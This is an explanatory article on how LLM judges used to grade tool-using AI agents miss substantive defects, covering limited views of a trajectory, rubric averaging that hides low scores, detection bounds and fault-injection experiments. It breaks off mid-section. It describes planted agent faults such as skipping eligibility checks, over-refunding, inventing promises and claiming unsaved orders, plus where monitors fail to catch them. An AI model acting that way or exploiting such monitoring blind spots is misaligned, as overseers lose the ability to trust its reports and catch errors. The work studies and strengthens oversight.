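# When LLM judges miss substantive defects in the work of AI agents

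## What model judges do and what it means to miss a defect

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads a piece of work and returns a score or a verdict. Developers use judges to grade AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by calling tools (such as a database, a search engine or a trading account), reading the results and choosing its next action. The judge usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria with a scale. Its verdicts contribute to benchmark results, decisions about which version of an agent to release, and the reward signals used to train later models. A judge misses a defect when it passes a run containing a fault that should have changed the verdict.

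Developers turned to model judges because the alternatives are slow or narrow. Human graders set the standard, but they are expensive and often disagree. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE compare a text with a reference text, which helps little when a task has many acceptable answers. Language models can quickly apply written criteria to open-ended work, and *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the spread of model judges to this combination of speed and flexibility. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, recommends combining code-based checks where possible, model judges where the task needs flexibility, and human graders for validation.

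Model judges can do a large share of the grading. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do administrative work in healthcare, GPT-5.4 graded 521 subtasks, 30.7% of the total. Companies running agents for real users have been more cautious about model judges. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners with 86 deployed systems and found that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation, with model judges as a supplement. Their data end in November 2025 and draw disproportionately on the researchers' own professional networks.

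### One grading call

Grading starts from the trajectory, the record of the agent's run. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, writes it as τ = (g, s₁, …, s_T, a), where g is the task, a is the final answer, and each step s_t holds the agent's reasoning, a tool call and what the tool returned. The judge receives a view of this record, V(τ), which may leave out most of it. Ghafouri's study of agents that work in electronic health records used four views:

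- the task and the final answer
- those two plus the tool calls
- the same plus the responses from the health record
- all of that plus the agent's reasoning

An outcome-only judge gets only the request and the final answer. A step judge gets the whole trajectory and is instructed to check each step.

Anthropic's illustrative rubric for a customer-support agent has three assertions: that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on the company policy it had looked up. Only the last concerns whether the agent handled the case correctly. In the same example, separate code checks confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity and processed the refund.

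The judge then returns its scores, as a number or a yes/no for each criterion, usually with a written rationale. To combine the scores, Anthropic lists a weighted total that must reach a threshold, a requirement that every grader pass, and hybrids of the two. A weighted total can hide a serious fault. Suppose five equally weighted criteria receive 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 out of 5. The mean is 4.2, which passes a threshold of 4, even though the 1 may record something that went badly wrong. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a stricter system at Meta, in which an explicit graph of logical operators combines the results of separate yes/no judges. If any one of the capability judges reports a fault, the conversation is marked as showing a gap in the agent's capability.

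The gate, which comes last, is the rule that turns scores into a decision to pass, block or release. It is ordinary software and acts only on the fields its developers connected to it.

### Substantive and surface defects

A surface defect, such as a clumsy sentence, a missing courtesy, or a dose written as 2.50 instead of 2.5, changes how the work reads but not whether it is sound. Ghafouri made 60 control trajectories with harmless edits of this kind, such as reordered fields or a trailing zero, to test whether judges were reacting to clinical errors or to any change.

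A substantive defect is a fault in the reasoning, evidence or action that should change the judge's verdict, however well the text reads. The result can still be correct. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, describes a support agent that refunds the correct amount without doing the required eligibility check. The customer receives the same reply as after a proper refund.

Some evaluators would pass that run. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee, and says it is often better to grade the product than the path. That advice is sound when the agent is free to choose its steps, but the written procedure requires the eligibility check, which exists to catch customers who are not eligible. Anyone testing a judge therefore has to decide beforehand which steps are required and how to rate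 the severity of defects. Ghafouri's severity scale runs from a process deviation with no plausible effect on the patient to permanent harm or death.

In this invented example, a trading agent is asked to review a holding of 500 shares in a manufacturer. One search returns three pieces of evidence: quarterly sales slightly below forecast, a notice that the company's largest customer has cancelled its contract, and an analyst's note calling the shares fairly priced. The agent cites all three, reasons that the cancellation is decisive, concludes "sell" and places an order to sell 500 shares. In its final message, the agent tells the client that the outlook has worsened and that it has traded accordingly. This run is correct, and two faulty copies are based on it.

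In the reversed-order copy, the evidence, reasoning and final message are the same, but the agent buys instead of selling. The missing-evidence copy omits the cancellation notice from both the search results and the reasoning, so the agent decides to sell, and does so, based only on slightly weak sales and a fair price.

The defects in the two copies require different checks. The reversed order contradicts a sentence elsewhere in the record, so a judge can find it by carefully comparing the two. The missing-evidence copy contains no contradiction, so the judge has to check whether the remaining evidence supports the conclusion. Selling might still be the right trade, but the record no longer gives an adequate reason for it.

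### Four places where detection can fail

The judge's input may not contain the defect. The final message is identical in the clean parent and both copies, so a judge given only that message cannot tell them apart. Adding the tool calls reveals the buy order but not the reasoning it contradicts, and the missing-evidence copy still looks identical to its parent because the agent ran the same search. Sometimes the decisive fact is outside the trajectory, in a file or a database record, as You and colleagues point out.

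A judge with the whole record may still miss the fault. It may praise the clear structure of the analysis, not mention the direction of the order, and pass the run. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that did most to establish the method, reports an early example of a judge missing an error. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer to a maths question as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one case, the question was elementary and GPT-4 solved it when asked separately, so the wrong answer it was judging had apparently misled it.

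A judge may also notice a defect but not lower the score for it. On the reversed-order copy, it might remark that the order seems inconsistent with the analysis and still give 4 out of 5, because the rubric covers only evidence, clarity and tone. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a similar result for a law essay that never cited the provision that decided the case. All three model judges remarked on the omission, but they gave the essay 5.5, 6.0 and 5.5. Human examiners gave it 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0, so the experts did not agree on how much the omission mattered. A bar-exam essay is also much simpler than an agent's run.

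Finally, the judge may give a defect a low score that has no effect, either because it is averaged with higher scores or because the gate doesn't use it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a clear case in a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its judge scored intent, brand voice and personalization. In 125 of 220 rounds, the judge also wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The judge filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice because it had no better category. The gate failed none of the 220 rounds, because it ignored the judge's scores and checked only for crashes, missing responses and violations of a few hard-coded assertions.

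In that case, the rubric lacked the right category and the gate wasn't connected to the rubric. The evidence calls for some caution because a keyword search sorted the notes by topic and no person confirmed each suspected bug. Still, the notes rule out the simplest explanation for why the gate flagged nothing, which is that the model had detected nothing.

An investigator can separate the four failures by checking, in order, whether the judge's view of the faulty run differs from its view of the clean parent, whether the rationale mentions the fault, whether the scores reflect that mention, and whether the gate responds to the scores. The rationale check is the least reliable because, as Mohammadi cautions, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict. "Not noticed" can therefore only mean that the fault left no trace in what the judge wrote. Separating the failures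 is still useful because they need different fixes. A better model won't catch a defect outside the judge's view, and if the gate ignores the scores, showing the judge more of the run won't change the outcome.

### Recall, false alarms and paired discrimination

A judge's recall is the share of defective runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct runs it flags. Suppose a tester copies 20 correct runs, plants one fault in each copy, and shows the judge all 40 runs separately. If the judge flags 15 of the faulty copies and 5 of the originals, its recall is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 25%.

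Paired discrimination, written Δ, is the flag rate on the faulty copies minus the flag rate on their own clean parents, here 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Ghafouri computes it pair by pair:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

where b₁₀ counts the pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, b₀₁ counts those in which it flags only the parent, and n is the number of pairs. If the judge above flagged only the copy in 11 pairs, only the parent in 1, both in 4 and neither in 4, the formula gives (11 − 1)/20, again 0.50. A second judge that flags 15 copies and 15 parents also has 75% recall, and its Δ is zero. It has a habit of flagging things.

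Mohammadi used a small open model with 8 billion parameters as a step judge on 300 faulty trajectories and 100 clean ones. It flagged 99% of the faulty trajectories, which would look excellent if only recall were reported, but it also flagged every clean one. Its Δ was −0.012.

Matching each copy with its own parent matters because judges flag clean runs more often in some kinds of case than in others. Another of Mohammadi's judges, which saw only the request and the reply, flagged between 0% and 76% of clean runs, depending on the scenario. If faults from one scenario are compared with clean runs from another, that difference can be mistaken for detection. Where no clean parents exist, as with ordinary production traffic, the nearest equivalent is recall minus the overall false-alarm rate, which statisticians call Youden's J and Luo and Gao call the net detection rate.

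### Why agreement with people is a different quantity

Most validations of a judge report something else, namely how often the judge and a human reviewer reach the same verdict. When defects are rare, that figure can be high for a judge that detects nothing. Take 100 runs of which 10 are defective, and a human reviewer who labels every one correctly. Three constructed judges give these results:

| Judge | Defective runs flagged (of 10) | Correct runs flagged (of 90) | Agreement | Recall | Cohen's kappa |
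|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| Flags selectively | 8 | 12 | 86% | 80% | 0.46 |
| Flags everything | 10 | 90 | 10% | 100% | 0 |

The judge that passes everything has the highest agreement in the table but misses every defect. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. This judge's observed agreement and chance agreement are both 90%, so its kappa is (0.90 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0, meaning its agreement is no better than chance.

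Kappa can still favour the judge that misses more violations. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 cases, 83 of which were real violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and Judge B missed 36, but Judge B raised about half as many false alarms. Because correct cases were so common, Judge B had the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85. Kappa calculated from the same counts also favours Judge B, at 0.42 against 0.38, while Youden's J favours Judge A, at 0.61 against 0.49. A team could reasonably prefer Judge B if false alarms were especially harmful, but it would need to know that it was accepting more missed violations in exchange, which an agreement figure does not show.

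The habit of reporting agreement between model judges and humans began with a study where agreement was the right measure. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model could stand in for people in comparing chatbot answers. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert-level reviewers on 80 two-turn questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Agreement suits this task because human votes are by definition the reference for human preference. But whether an agent bought after concluding in its own analysis that it should sell is a question of fact, which a reviewer can get wrong.

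Agreement with human reviewers remains a common check on judges of agents. *HealthAdminBench* reports that its judge matched 112 of 120 human reviews, or 93.3%. The reviewers looked at 30 subtasks that the judge had passed and 30 that it had failed, a better sample than one consisting almost entirely of passes. Because the sample was selected by the judge's verdicts, it shows how reliable a pass or a fail is, but estimating recall also requires knowing how common each verdict is across the whole benchmark. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), people chose the same label as the judges for 33 of 40 agent messages, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then read the run behind each of the seven disagreements and found two in which the judges' label had helped the model pass.

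Since 2023, it has also become common for judges to assess an agent's whole trajectory. Anthropic suggests using an isolated judge for each dimension of a task instead of one judge for everything. Luo and Gao object to the older way of validating judges, writing that "Agreement is not fidelity", and measure both their judges and their human raters against independently audited labels. Ghafouri and Mohammadi plant known faults so that the right answer does not depend on a reviewer's opinion. Other developers have built judges that can run code, open files or look up sources before they decide. You et al. compared five of these on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, but those benchmarks mostly test preference and do little to measure how well a judge finds missing evidence.

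## What theory says a judge can and cannot detect

We can use elementary probability to work out which defects no judge can detect from the information it is given, and simple arithmetic to see how work with a defect can pass the gate even though the judge counted that defect in its score.

### Faults that leave the view unchanged

If V(τ) = V(τ₀) for a faulty run τ and its clean parent τ₀, the judge reads identical text for both runs. This happens with an outcome-only judge when the support agent issues its refund without the eligibility check.

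A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so one input can produce different verdicts on different occasions. Let q(v) be the probability that the judge flags a run when its view is v. By assumption, the verdict depends only on the view and on chance, and chance works the same way whichever run the view came from. The judge therefore flags the faulty run with probability q(V(τ)) and the parent with probability q(V(τ₀)). The views are equal, so the probabilities are equal too, and the expected difference is

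q(V(τ)) − q(V(τ₀)) = 0

Every pair of this kind contributes zero, so the expected paired discrimination Δ over all of them is also zero.

The argument does not depend on recall. Mohammadi, who states the result for judges that see only the request and the reply, found that recall can vary widely in this situation. One model flagged between 34% and 76% of such faults, depending on the fault type. With the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, it flagged 20% to 26%, but Δ was zero both times.

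The result concerns an expected value, and Δ measured on a small sample varies around it. If a judge flags half of all views at random, Δ measured on 20 pairs has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 0.16, so a measured Δ of 0.15 would be no evidence of detection. Mohammadi removed nearly all of this noise by making the model always output its most probable next word. The verdict, stated confidence and rationale then matched in all 151 pairs.

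V must also include everything that reaches the model. If the faulty copy reaches it with a different file name or timestamp from its parent, the views are not equal. If the judge retains information from runs it graded earlier, V includes that information as well as the current text.

### Faults that show in some runs

Many faults change the view in only some runs. Let P₁ be the distribution of views that faulty runs produce, and P₀ the distribution that their clean parents produce. The total variation distance, TV(P₀, P₁), is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one set of views. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no view could come from both.

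A judge with no randomness flags every view in some set A and passes the rest. Its recall is P₁(A) and its false-alarm rate is P₀(A), so by definition the difference cannot exceed the total variation distance. For a judge with random output, the difference is the sum over all views of

q(v) × [P₁(v) − P₀(v)]

Because q(v) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the judge always flags the views that are more probable under P₁ and never flags the others. That is a judge with no randomness, so the same ceiling holds. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents to protect private information, proves this step for any random function of a view. The general limit is therefore

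recall − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

and when P₀ covers the matched parents, the left-hand side is the expected Δ.

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) derives the same limit for balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity. Balanced accuracy can be at most ½ + ½TV, and a judge reaches this limit if it flags a view exactly when faulty runs are more likely than clean ones to produce it.

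Suppose a fault leaves the final message unchanged in 80% of runs and in the other 20% produces a message that no clean run would contain. The distance is 0.2. The best outcome-only judge flags only the telltale messages, for a recall of 20% and no false alarms. To raise recall further, it must also flag messages that appear in clean runs. If it flags half of those at random, recall rises to 60%, but false alarms rise to 50% and Δ falls to 0.10. Having several models vote on the record, or debate it, does not raise the limit, because the final verdict is still a random function of one view.

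A claim that the distance is zero needs a mechanical check. Xu's test cases involved an assistant that serves several customers and sometimes gives one customer another's personal details. Two frontier models certified all 40 handwritten cases in the first version as impossible to decide from a single reply, but the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so distrusting large values would have beaten chance. Xu rebuilt the cases by drawing two values at random and tossing a coin to decide which was the leak, and then had to withdraw three findings based on the first version.

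### Judges that can look things up

You et al. argue for more active judges because an ordinary judge is limited to the input it is given. They write such a judge as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under evaluation, C is the material supplied with it, such as a rubric or reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. The pair (x, C) may omit the state of the outside world and facts that the model never learned, such as the current prescribing information for a drug. A judge confined to the pair cannot obtain the missing evidence and has to fall back on its prior expectations, which may also lead it to mark down a valid approach that it does not recognise.

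An active judge chooses an action, such as opening a file or repeating a search, receives an observation, and updates its notes before acting again. Its verdict depends on x, C and all the observations. The unchanged-view proof no longer applies because the observations can differ even when the text of the two runs is identical. In the refund case, a search of the eligibility system's log would find an entry after the clean run and none after the faulty one.

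The judge still has to make a query that exposes the difference. Looking up the refunded amount would return the correct figure in both cases. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) state the general limit for safety gates that must act on incomplete information in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. They replace the total variation distance with the largest distance that any probing strategy can achieve. If no available query distinguishes a safe situation from an unsafe one, the probability of admitting the bad action and the probability of rejecting the good one sum to at least 1, however many queries the gate makes.

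Ghafouri's simulated health-record server acknowledges new orders without saving them, so a judge that queried the patient's record afterwards would find no order, whether the agent had submitted one or only claimed to. To tell these cases apart, the judge would need the log of submitted requests.

Asking a model to imagine the answer to a query does not help. When Xu told models to predict what a second run would have returned and compare it with the first, they scored 50.4% balanced accuracy, which is about chance. They scored 90.0% when given the result of a real second run and the same comparison rule, but only 65.8% without the rule, so a judge with tools also needs to know how to use what it finds.

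### The two faulty trades

The reversed-order trade shows that a change in what the judge sees is necessary for detection but not sufficient. Suppose a judge sees only the orders from many cases, and selling is right in half of them and buying in the other half. Reversing every order makes each copy differ from its parent. But half of the faulty runs and half of the clean runs contain a buy order, so the distributions are identical and the judge cannot use the order alone to distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

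If the judge also sees the conclusion of each analysis, the distance rises from 0 to 1. In clean runs, the buy or sell order always matches the conclusion, while in faulty runs it is always the opposite, so no combination of conclusion and order occurs in both groups. A few lines of code comparing the two fields would catch every reversal without a false alarm.

The missing-evidence copy has no such pair of fields to compare. Even a judge that sees the whole record can't compare it with the parent, and many genuine searches return two items instead of three. The remaining clue is the weak case for selling, but some correct runs also rely on weak evidence, so the distance is somewhere between 0 and 1.

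Deleting contrary evidence can remove even this clue. Suppose the search had also returned a later notice that the customer had renewed its contract, so the right decision was to hold the shares. Someone deletes that notice, and the agent sells because of the cancellation. The record is now identical to that of the original, correct run, in which there was no renewal, so no judge could tell from the record that a document is missing.

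The judge needs information from outside the record to catch such a deletion. Under a required-evidence rule, any decision to sell might have to cite the status of the company's largest customers. That would catch the copy with no cancellation notice, but not the one with the deleted renewal, because that copy still cites the customer's status. A list of everything the search returned would catch both, if the search system compiled it and whoever removed the document could not edit it. A judge that repeated the search could also find the document if it was still available.

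### How averaging hides a defect the judge scored

Suppose now that the judge sees the defect, notices it and lowers a score. If the total is the mean of K equally weighted criteria, and the defect lowers one of them by d points while leaving the others alone, then

new total = old total − d/K

With five criteria, a two-point drop on one of them lowers an average of 4.6 to 4.2. If the gate passes anything at 3.5 or above, the run still passes. To fail it, the drop would have to exceed 5 × (4.6 − 3.5) = 5.5 points, but the largest possible drop on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4, so no single criterion can block this run. With three criteria, a drop of 4 would lower the average by 1.33 points and the run would fail. Adding criteria makes a rubric look more rigorous, but averaging then gives each criterion less weight.

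Current evaluations use averages of this kind. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research practical questions, scores a report by the weighted share of rubric items it satisfies. The base score in *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning, is the unweighted share. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) used rubrics with 16 to 77 criteria per task. If the weights were equal, failing one criterion out of 77 would lower the score by 1.3 points out of 100. Of its 3,934 criteria, 415 have negative weights and work as penalties, but they are part of the same sum, so good marks elsewhere can offset them.

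Averaging scores across criteria is a reasonable way to rank systems by how much of a task they complete, but a poor way to decide whether one run is safe to release. An average is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. A veto is non-compensatory, meaning that a run fails if a designated criterion falls below its limit, whatever its other scores. A minimum rule goes further and gives every criterion a veto by using the lowest score as the total.

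In the following constructed example, the mean and the minimum must each reach 3.5, and the veto applies if "order matches decision" scores below 4.

| Run | Evidence | Reasoning | Order matches decision | Clarity | Tone | Mean | Minimum | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean parent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.6, pass | 4, pass | pass |
| Reversed order | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.2, pass | 3, fail | fail |
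| Sound but badly written | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.2, pass | 2, fail | pass |

The mean gives the reversed trade and the badly written report the same score. The minimum rule blocks both, even though the report's only fault is its prose. Only the veto separates them, because someone decided in advance that the direction of the order matters more than clarity.

Strict rules increase false alarms. If each of K criteria independently fails a clean run with probability f, a minimum rule rejects a share 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ of clean runs. With f at 5%, that is 23% for five criteria and 64% for twenty. The share is lower if the errors tend to fall on the same runs. Restricting the veto to a few criteria also reduces false alarms. Wan and colleagues apply the same formula to an agent that may resubmit after a rejection. If a gate wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals and its errors are independent, it has a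 40% chance of admitting at least one of ten bad proposals.

Many rubrics list criteria but give no rule for combining them, so the judge has to weigh them itself. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example in which one permissible weighting favours response A by 0.70 to 0.30 and another favours response B by the same margin. The study also gave judges a rule that allows a winner only when one response is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Six open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases in which the criteria conflicted and the rule therefore allowed none. It is safer to have the judge return a separate score for each criterion and to combine the scores with ordinary code.

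*From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and the individual judgments fixed and found that different weightings and hierarchies did not consistently improve accuracy. This result does not extend to vetoes, because reweighting or nesting the scores still lets strong criteria offset weak ones. The study's broader conclusion, that the content of the criteria matters more than the weighting, fits the arithmetic, because no combining rule can act on a defect that no criterion covers.

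### When no criterion names the defect

Without "order matches decision" in the table's rubric, a judge that applies the other four criteria as written gives the reversed trade 5, 5, 4 and 4, the same scores as its parent. The drop d is then zero on every remaining criterion, so the mean, the minimum and any veto on those criteria give both runs the same result, even if the judge's rationale describes the fault perfectly.

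This is the unchanged-view result again, one stage later. A gate that reads only the scores has the scores as its view, and therefore

TV(gate decisions) ≤ TV(scores) ≤ TV(judge's views)

where each term is the distance between faulty and clean runs at that stage. Later stages can lose information about a fault but cannot restore it.

A defect that no criterion names sometimes lowers the score by accident. A judge that notices the reversed order may give the reasoning a lower mark than its criterion warrants, a spillover called a halo effect. Evaluators usually try to prevent this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges each criterion separately in its main method for this reason, and *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based grading, makes a separate model call for each one. Separate calls make each score easier to interpret, but they also remove this way for an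 unnamed defect to lower the total. *Autorubric* lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, which helps when the view lacks the relevant evidence, but this option exists only for criteria that someone has written down.

The rubric matters even more when the judge is deliberately given less information. In *MA-Bench*, the judge never sees the packet of source material behind a planning task, so that it grades the brief against the rubric and not against its own reading of the scenario. This makes grading more consistent, but if a brief misstates a fact from the packet and no rubric item covers that fact, the judge lacks the evidence to notice the error and has nowhere to record it.

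### What a stronger model would change

An obvious objection is that today's judges are careless readers and that better models will solve the problem. For some of these limits, that is plausible. Xu divides a judge's shortfall from perfect balanced accuracy into three parts:

- the irreducible part, (1 − TV)/2, which no judge can recover from that view
- the knowledge part, where the view contains a signal but the judge lacks the background facts to recognise it
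- the utilisation part, where the judge had everything it needed and did not use it

Xu's experiments found a large utilisation part. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was of an obviously wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100% on these cases, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. Xu also tested seven of the models with an extra sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field, and their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Where the distance was zero, the same sentence did not help (50.3% without it and 49.2% with it). The newest models in this test were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may well use more of the signal.

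*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested whether five 2026 models could find the step at which a fault had entered an agent's run. With the full record, accuracy ranged from 40.3% to 100%. Zhu and Pu then hid the content of the agent's decisions, so that each run's record was identical to that of a paired run whose fault had entered at a different step. All five models fell to 0%, so the stronger models' ability did not help them once the relevant evidence was gone. The theory allows up to 50%, since a guess can be right for one run in each pair, but 98.1% of the answers pointed to a later step, where the fault took effect. The workflows were synthetic, and finding where a fault began is harder than noticing that one exists.

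A judge's ability may matter more on real runs than on planted faults. When Mohammadi let a model drive the support agent, none of its 60 replies matched the scripted reply word for word. An agent that skips a check may also phrase its answer a little differently, and a stronger judge could learn to use such cues. Greater knowledge also helps, because a judge that already knows about the cancelled contract may ask why the agent never mentions it. The judge's view still limits how well it can detect faults, but for natural faults that limit will often be above zero.

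A better model may also be more likely to say that it cannot tell. Zhu and Pu gave models detailed records that fitted two different origins equally well and told them to report when the evidence was insufficient. Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. An answer of "cannot tell" could prompt a developer to show the judge more of the run or pass the case to a person. But it does not identify the faulty runs, because a judge whose view of a faulty run is identical to its view of the clean run it was derived from would have to give the same answer for both.

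A more capable judge does not change how the scores are averaged. It might give the reversed order a 1 instead of a 3, but with five equally weighted criteria the average would be 3.8, and the run would still pass the 3.5 gate. The judge could make the run fail by lowering the other scores too, but it would then be ignoring what the rubric tells it to score.

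## Experiments that plant faults in the records of tool-using agents

Theory sets an upper limit on what a judge could detect from a given view. To measure how much a judge detects in practice, experimenters plant known faults in copies of correct runs, a method called fault injection. Runs that went wrong on their own are less suitable because reviewers may mislabel them and they have no correct version for comparison.

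### The method's roots in mutation testing

Software engineers have used this method since the 1970s to check how good their tests are. A test suite runs a program on many inputs and checks the results. When every test passes, the program may be sound, or the tests may be too weak to find its faults. To tell which, engineers make many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as an "and" in place of an "or", and run the suite on every copy. They call these copies mutants, and say that the suite kills a mutant if any test gives a different result on it than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, leaving out those that always behave like the original. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces the idea to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton.

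Two assumptions connect these tiny changes with real faults. The first is that programmers are competent, so a faulty program is usually close to a correct one. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, bases its theory on a programmer who understands the task well. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. Jia and Harman describe experiments by Jeff Offutt in which tests that killed single-change mutants also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes.

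An experimenter can test a judge this way by treating a correct trajectory as the program and the judge as the test suite. The analogy fails in two ways. Engineers first confirm that the original program passes the suite, so any failure on a mutant must come from the change. A judge may flag the correct run as well, so it should be scored on whether it can tell each altered run from its original, not on the share of altered runs it flags (the mutation score). Engineers also discard mutants that behave like the original, since a change with no effect is not a fault. But an agent that skips an eligibility check may still send the usual reply, and the skipped check is a defect even though the reply is unchanged.

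### A support desk and a hospital record

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk that handles refund requests for an online shop. The agent has seven tools to identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and reply. Under a written procedure, the agent must check eligibility before moving any money, refund exactly the authorised amount, and tell the customer only what the tool responses support. In two of the six scenarios, the customer is due a refund, in full or minus a restocking fee. In the other four, the agent must escalate because the refund window has closed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the shop has already refunded it.

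The desk enforces very little of this procedure. Its refund tool issues refunds even if the agent hasn't checked eligibility, as a real payment system would.

In the main experiment, a fixed six-step script takes the agent's place and does everything correctly. To make a faulty run, a program changes one step of the script and runs the new version on a fresh copy of the desk, so every tool response is genuine. Mohammadi produced 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. The most informative judges are an outcome-only judge and a step judge, both versions of Qwen2.5 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The other three are a smaller step judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, a majority vote over three samples from the 14B step judge, and a checker with eight coded rules.

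Ghafouri adapted the design to agents that work in health records, where some errors could do far more harm than others. MedAgentBench supplied 300 physician-written tasks on a simulated record server with 100 de-identified patients. Only three of these require a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 more. Two open-weight agents attempted every task twice, for 1,260 runs. A run could serve as a clean parent only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker, which covers patient identity, required laboratory checks, doses, and whether reported values match the record. Where no suitable run existed, Ghafouri used a script based on the benchmark's reference solutions. Of the 193 clean parents, 137 are agent runs and 56 are scripts.

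The 416 faulty copies contain eight types of fault, such as an order for the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. Six open-weight judges, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, graded the copies, the original records and 60 harmless edits under eight combinations of view and instruction.

### High recall with no detection

These are the support-desk results for the two main judges. Paired discrimination, Δ, covers the 251 faulty runs whose parent was among the 100 clean runs the judges graded.

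| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Outcome-only judge: recall (Δ) | Step judge: recall (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | no | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | no | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | no | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | no | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
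| Stops early and promises to get back to the customer | yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

The zeros in the first four rows follow from the proof for unchanged views, but the experiment also explains the recall figures beside them. The outcome-only judge's recall is twice as high for skipped checks as for wrong tool calls because of the kinds of case in which these faults occur, not because skipped checks are easier to catch. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 clean runs on orders already refunded, but none of the 50 other clean escalations. A skipped check or an excessive refund can occur only where a refund is due, and there the judge flags most runs whether or not they contain a fault. A vague instruction is unlikely to explain these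 false alarms, because the prompt told the judge that being unable to see the steps is no evidence of failure.

Dividing the faults by their consequences doesn't solve the problem. The outcome-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or no action, and 45% of those that left the result correct. This gap doesn't show that the judge is better at noticing serious errors, because 55 of its 105 flags on the first group were on runs whose text was identical to the parent's. After pairing, the figures fall to +0.393 and +0.048, and all of the remaining detection comes from the two fault types that change the reply.

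Ghafouri's six judges behaved in much the same way. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs, and their Δ was −0.01 for faults that left the answer unchanged and only 0.01 for faults that changed it. A judge cannot tell that an altered laboratory value in the answer is wrong without the record to check it against.

The 14B step judge caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 clean runs, although with so few clean runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. Except for early stops, it also named the exact step of each fault it detected. It was less reliable at identifying the type of fault, which it got wrong in 74 of its 257 detections. A team that used these labels to decide which part of an agent to repair would often choose the wrong part.

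The 8B step judge flagged every clean run and 99% of the faulty ones. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was still 0.852, about what a program that flagged everything would get on this set. The model wrote only 15 different rationales across all 400 verdicts. But in 222 of its 297 correct detections it named the step that Mohammadi had altered, so its choice of step did respond to the fault even though its verdict did not.

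A small model can do better than this as a judge. Qwen3 8B, the smallest judge in the clinical study, reached a Δ of 0.67 and raised false alarms on 13% of clean runs. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, and Mohammadi notes that testing one model with one prompt cannot show whether the model or the prompt caused the poor results.

### What the judge sees and what it is asked

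The two 14B judges differed in both their instructions and their views, so either difference could explain the step judge's advantage. Mohammadi published predictions and then tested all four combinations of view and instructions. This round included the parent runs missing from the first, which brought the number of clean runs to 141.

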